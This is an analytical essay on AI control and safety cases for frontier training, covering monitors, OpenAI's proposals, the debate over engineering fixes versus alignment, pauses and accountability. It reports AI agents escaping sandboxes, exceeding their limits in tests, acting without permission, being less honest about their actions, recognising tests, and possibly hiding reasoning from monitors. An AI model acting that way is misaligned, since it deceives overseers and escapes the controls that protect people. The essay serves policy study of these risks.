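Automated monitors can improve along with the models they watch. OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models, so that its safeguards keep pace. But Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) warn in the Singapore Consensus that when AI systems supervise other AI systems, people may struggle to understand and verify the supervision. If a monitor and the model it watches come from the same model family, they may also share blind spots, which would increase the share of failures that extra safeguards can't prevent.

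No one knows whether control can keep up indefinitely as systems grow more capable, and Manheim and Homewood cite researchers who argue that it is impossible in principle. Developers therefore need a way to decide whether their safeguards are good enough for the system they have now.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. A safety case for a nuclear plant has to explain why a particular valve, together with everything else, keeps the risk acceptably low, whereas a regulator's checklist records only whether the plant has the valve.

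Here is what a much simplified case for a training run might contain:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | No agent in this run will cause serious harm outside the training cluster |
| Argument | The cluster has no internet connection; if an agent finds one anyway, a monitor will raise the alarm and staff will end the run before the agent can do serious harm |
| Evidence | The results of attacks on the sandbox; the share of test attacks the monitor caught; times from unannounced shutdown drills |
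| Condition for withdrawal | An agent reaches an outside system, the monitor stops working, or a drill takes longer than the argument allows |

The condition for withdrawal keeps the case from remaining valid regardless of what happens. If a drill takes two hours and the argument was based on 30 minutes, the developer has to stop the run or make a new argument. Writing the argument down also exposes assumptions about independence, so a reader of this example can ask whether a fault that opened a connection could also silence the monitor.

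#### OpenAI's September proposal

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally, the documentation would be a full safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". OpenAI admits that such cases will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI ability brings new and complex behaviour.

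The guidelines cover alignment, containment and monitoring. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the main measures:

- Developers should avoid rewarding models for cheating, and track how often models recognise that they are in a test, with thresholds that block further progress.
- They should use versions of the model from the run itself to attack the sandbox and every service the model could reach.
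- They should keep transcripts in storage that nobody can overwrite.
- An alert should reach someone on call and automatically pause the run before it leads to harm.

OpenAI also advises against letting automated graders see a model's written reasoning, because training could then teach the model to hide suspicious reasoning from the monitors. This is a sensible attempt to stop one safeguard from damaging another.

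The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not how companies and customers use the finished model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by November the company had added safety cases to its own processes and required a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before it goes to customers. The commentator Mowshowitz wrote in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that the September plan might not be enough but would be far better than existing practice if OpenAI carried it out in full.

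#### Can the method work for AI?

In *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, Long (2026), a doctoral student in the University of York's safety research community, questions whether it is clear how to apply safety engineering to advanced AI. Engineers normally begin by defining the boundaries of the system they are responsible for, then state the conditions in which it will operate. They usually focus on harm from its intended use rather than from attacks.

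These safeguards are difficult to apply to a capable agent. If the agent delegates work to another company's agent, the developer has to decide whether the second agent is inside the boundary. A general-purpose agent can also encounter conditions that nobody listed. Intended use becomes hard to separate from attack, because an agent doing its operator's task may search for weaknesses much as an attacker would.

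These problems are less serious for a training run than for a product. The developer chooses the tasks, owns the machines and can cut the connections, so the conditions are at least partly known. That makes training a good place to start, though a sound case that the safeguards hold in training is weak evidence of what the model will do with access to a customer's mailbox.

Much of the evidence also comes from replaying past incidents. In an earlier test of monitoring for long tasks, OpenAI replayed cases of misaligned behaviour and found that the new safeguards caught considerably more of it. OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. Such results belong in a safety case, but they can't support claims about behaviour that a more capable model has not yet shown.

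### The dispute over what to fix

#### Engineering failures

Yann LeCun has "zero concerns" about the incidents and calls them "totally preventable" (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). He said the agents "are doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and blamed sandboxes that were "leaky and horribly designed".

A lot of evidence supports him. Even the Singapore Consensus, whose contributors include people deeply worried about AI, says that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. Business Today reports that when OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face attack through its expanded monitoring system, the alarm came about 30 minutes after the agents escaped. That would have left staff more than a day to stop them.

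Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, thinks that calling an agent reckless shifts attention from the company that designed it and failed to contain it. In The Indian Express' *Godfather of AI calls OpenAI-linked AI agent data breach ‘deeply concerning’*, she treats deceptive behaviour as evidence that the safety case was inadequate and wants enforceable duties on companies.

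But the next incident may be harder to prevent. AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, by writers sceptical of catastrophic predictions, agrees that known methods would have stopped the July attack. But it rejects the idea that companies need only apply 30-year-old security methods, arguing that controlling more capable agents will take new research. LeCun's claim that the agents did what they were asked also fits some cases badly. In AISI's tests, some agents had everything they needed to solve the task properly and exceeded their limits anyway.

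#### Models that respect limits

Others see containment as a way to gain time, because they expect that agents will eventually need so much access that safety will depend on whether they respect limits they could break. OpenAI's plan moves in this direction. It relies more on sandboxes and monitoring during training, when OpenAI is less certain of a model's alignment, and more on alignment and other controls once the model has broader access.

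Everyday use supports this position better than the July attack does. A useful agent has to change things in the world, and a sandbox cannot block foolish cancellations while allowing sensible ones. The dental agent needs some understanding of why the woman wants an appointment. In Anthropic's tests, an internal research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real, although no barrier forced it to.

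More capable models aren't reliably better aligned. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September after it did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. Mowshowitz quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the model was less honest about its actions and sometimes went ahead without asking permission. OpenAI caught this in testing, but a model that recognised the tests might have hidden it. AI as Normal Technology concludes that extra money from companies would do more good spent on control, since alignment has already received most of the attention and investment.

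#### Both at once

The scientists who signed the October letter want both better alignment and stronger sandboxes. They warn that without immediate changes such incidents will continue, and that future ones will do far more damage, according to dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet*.

Flaws in a firewall and flaws in a model's training have different origins, so a developer that works on both should see its safeguards fail together less often than one that builds another firewall. Recent incidents also support working on both, because companies have had sandboxes fail and models misbehave within the same few months.

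However, alignment and monitoring are less independent than they seem. Monitors that read a model's reasoning work best when the model is open about its plans. If training produced a model that concealed its intentions, the developer would lose much of both safeguards at once. This makes barriers that don't depend on the model's honesty, such as a missing connection or a cap on payments, especially valuable. The call for both safeguards also leaves open what a developer should do with a powerful model before either is ready.

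#### Slowing down

One answer is to pause so that safeguards can catch up, because developers can add abilities faster than they can test the safeguards around them. The best evidence that this works is OpenAI's September pause, which gave the company time to find and fix previously unknown flaws before it resumed training on 1 October. If training had continued, the models could have found those flaws.

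The case for waiting becomes stronger as AI systems take over developing their successors. The National Law Review reports one developer's warning that misalignment could compound with each generation until people lose control. Human reviewers would also have less influence, because the current system might make the most important decisions about the next one. OpenAI says nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement "unless and until it can be done safely", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*.

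The main objection to a pause is that some developers would not join it. Bengio and colleagues cite estimates that models with publicly downloadable weights are 3 to 12 months behind the leading closed ones. If only the leading developers paused, and for longer than that, the most capable models might soon be ones anyone could run without safeguards. Defenders would also lose new models' help in finding flaws that software owners could then repair. The Singapore Consensus reports that new models have raised the number of real vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000 per cent.

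Shared rules would put developers who wait at less of a disadvantage. OpenAI has proposed a series of agreed capability thresholds. Before passing each one, developers would show that their safeguards are adequate, beginning with how well people can monitor a model. The proposal does not specify where a threshold lies or how to pass the check, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary. Mowshowitz reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to form a joint standards body by early 2027.

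AI as Normal Technology offers some reassurance to opponents of a general slowdown. Agents' misbehaviour became widely known while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their traces, so society had time to react. But investigators are most likely to find the agents that hide badly. The same writers also admit they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions and underestimated how fast abilities such as hacking could improve.

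A pause that ends when the developer has a sound safety case is easier to defend than one with a fixed date. Three weeks may be enough if the tests are good, while a six-month pause achieves little if nobody fixes anything during it. But whoever judges the safety case must not lose money each day the pause continues.

### What the safeguards cost

OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power used by the activity it watches. A developer with a fixed amount of computing power would therefore get about 17 per cent less work done (1 − 1/1.2). The company also reported "great cost and delays" from rebuilding its research systems, and many tasks stayed on hold until staff moved them to more secure machines.

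Isolation also makes training less realistic. OpenAI says it will keep training offline until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but Engadget notes that the company hasn't said what those improvements would be. Until it does, engineers can't tell when the restriction has served its purpose, and outsiders have no way to judge whether the company lifted it too early.

Large companies can bear these costs more easily. A developer with thousands of staff can run its own offline copy of the web and attack its sandboxes every day, but a start-up with three engineers would struggle to do the same. El Destape's *Está delirando* reports that LeCun sees a bigger danger in large technology firms shaping the rules to protect themselves from newcomers than in human extinction. This worry deserves some weight when the leading developers are designing the standards. *The AI policy window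 is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) sets out OpenAI's support for mandatory national rules based on what a model can do. Such rules would spare a small company with a weak model, but not one trying to catch up with the leaders.

### Control by whom?

Good safeguards keep an AI system under its operator's control, but they don't make the operator answerable to anyone else. A company with excellent isolation, permissions and shutdown controls could use its system to spy on its critics without any safeguard failing. Manheim and Homewood similarly write that meeting the requirements for meaningful oversight doesn't necessarily ensure accountability.

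Stix and colleagues describe a hypothetical scenario in which a company keeps its most advanced systems to itself and uses them to speed up its own research. The company could then gain economic and political power that nobody outside could see or restrain, and eventually threaten democratic institutions. Better control over the systems wouldn't prevent this and could make the company more effective.

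Security measures can make misuse by leaders harder to notice. Stix and colleagues recommend limiting which employees can use advanced internal systems, possibly with security clearances. This helps prevent theft and careless use, but it also leaves fewer people in a position to object. They would offset this by setting up a separate oversight board and sharing information about the systems with selected government agencies. That information also gives the government more power, so courts and legislatures would need some way to see how officials use it.

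OpenAI has kept the final decision on safeguards inside the company. Under its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, which it is revising, an internal group recommends safeguards, company leaders can approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. In ITWeb's *Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time*, Arthur Goldstuck of the research firm World Wide Worx compares companies that police themselves to a wolf guarding a henhouse, and says that only serious consequences such as prison will work.

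Prison would punish someone after the harm. A safety case could hold a company accountable earlier if its leaders had to persuade an outside body they couldn't overrule. That body would need the power to read the safety case, test the evidence and stop the run when a condition for withdrawal was met.
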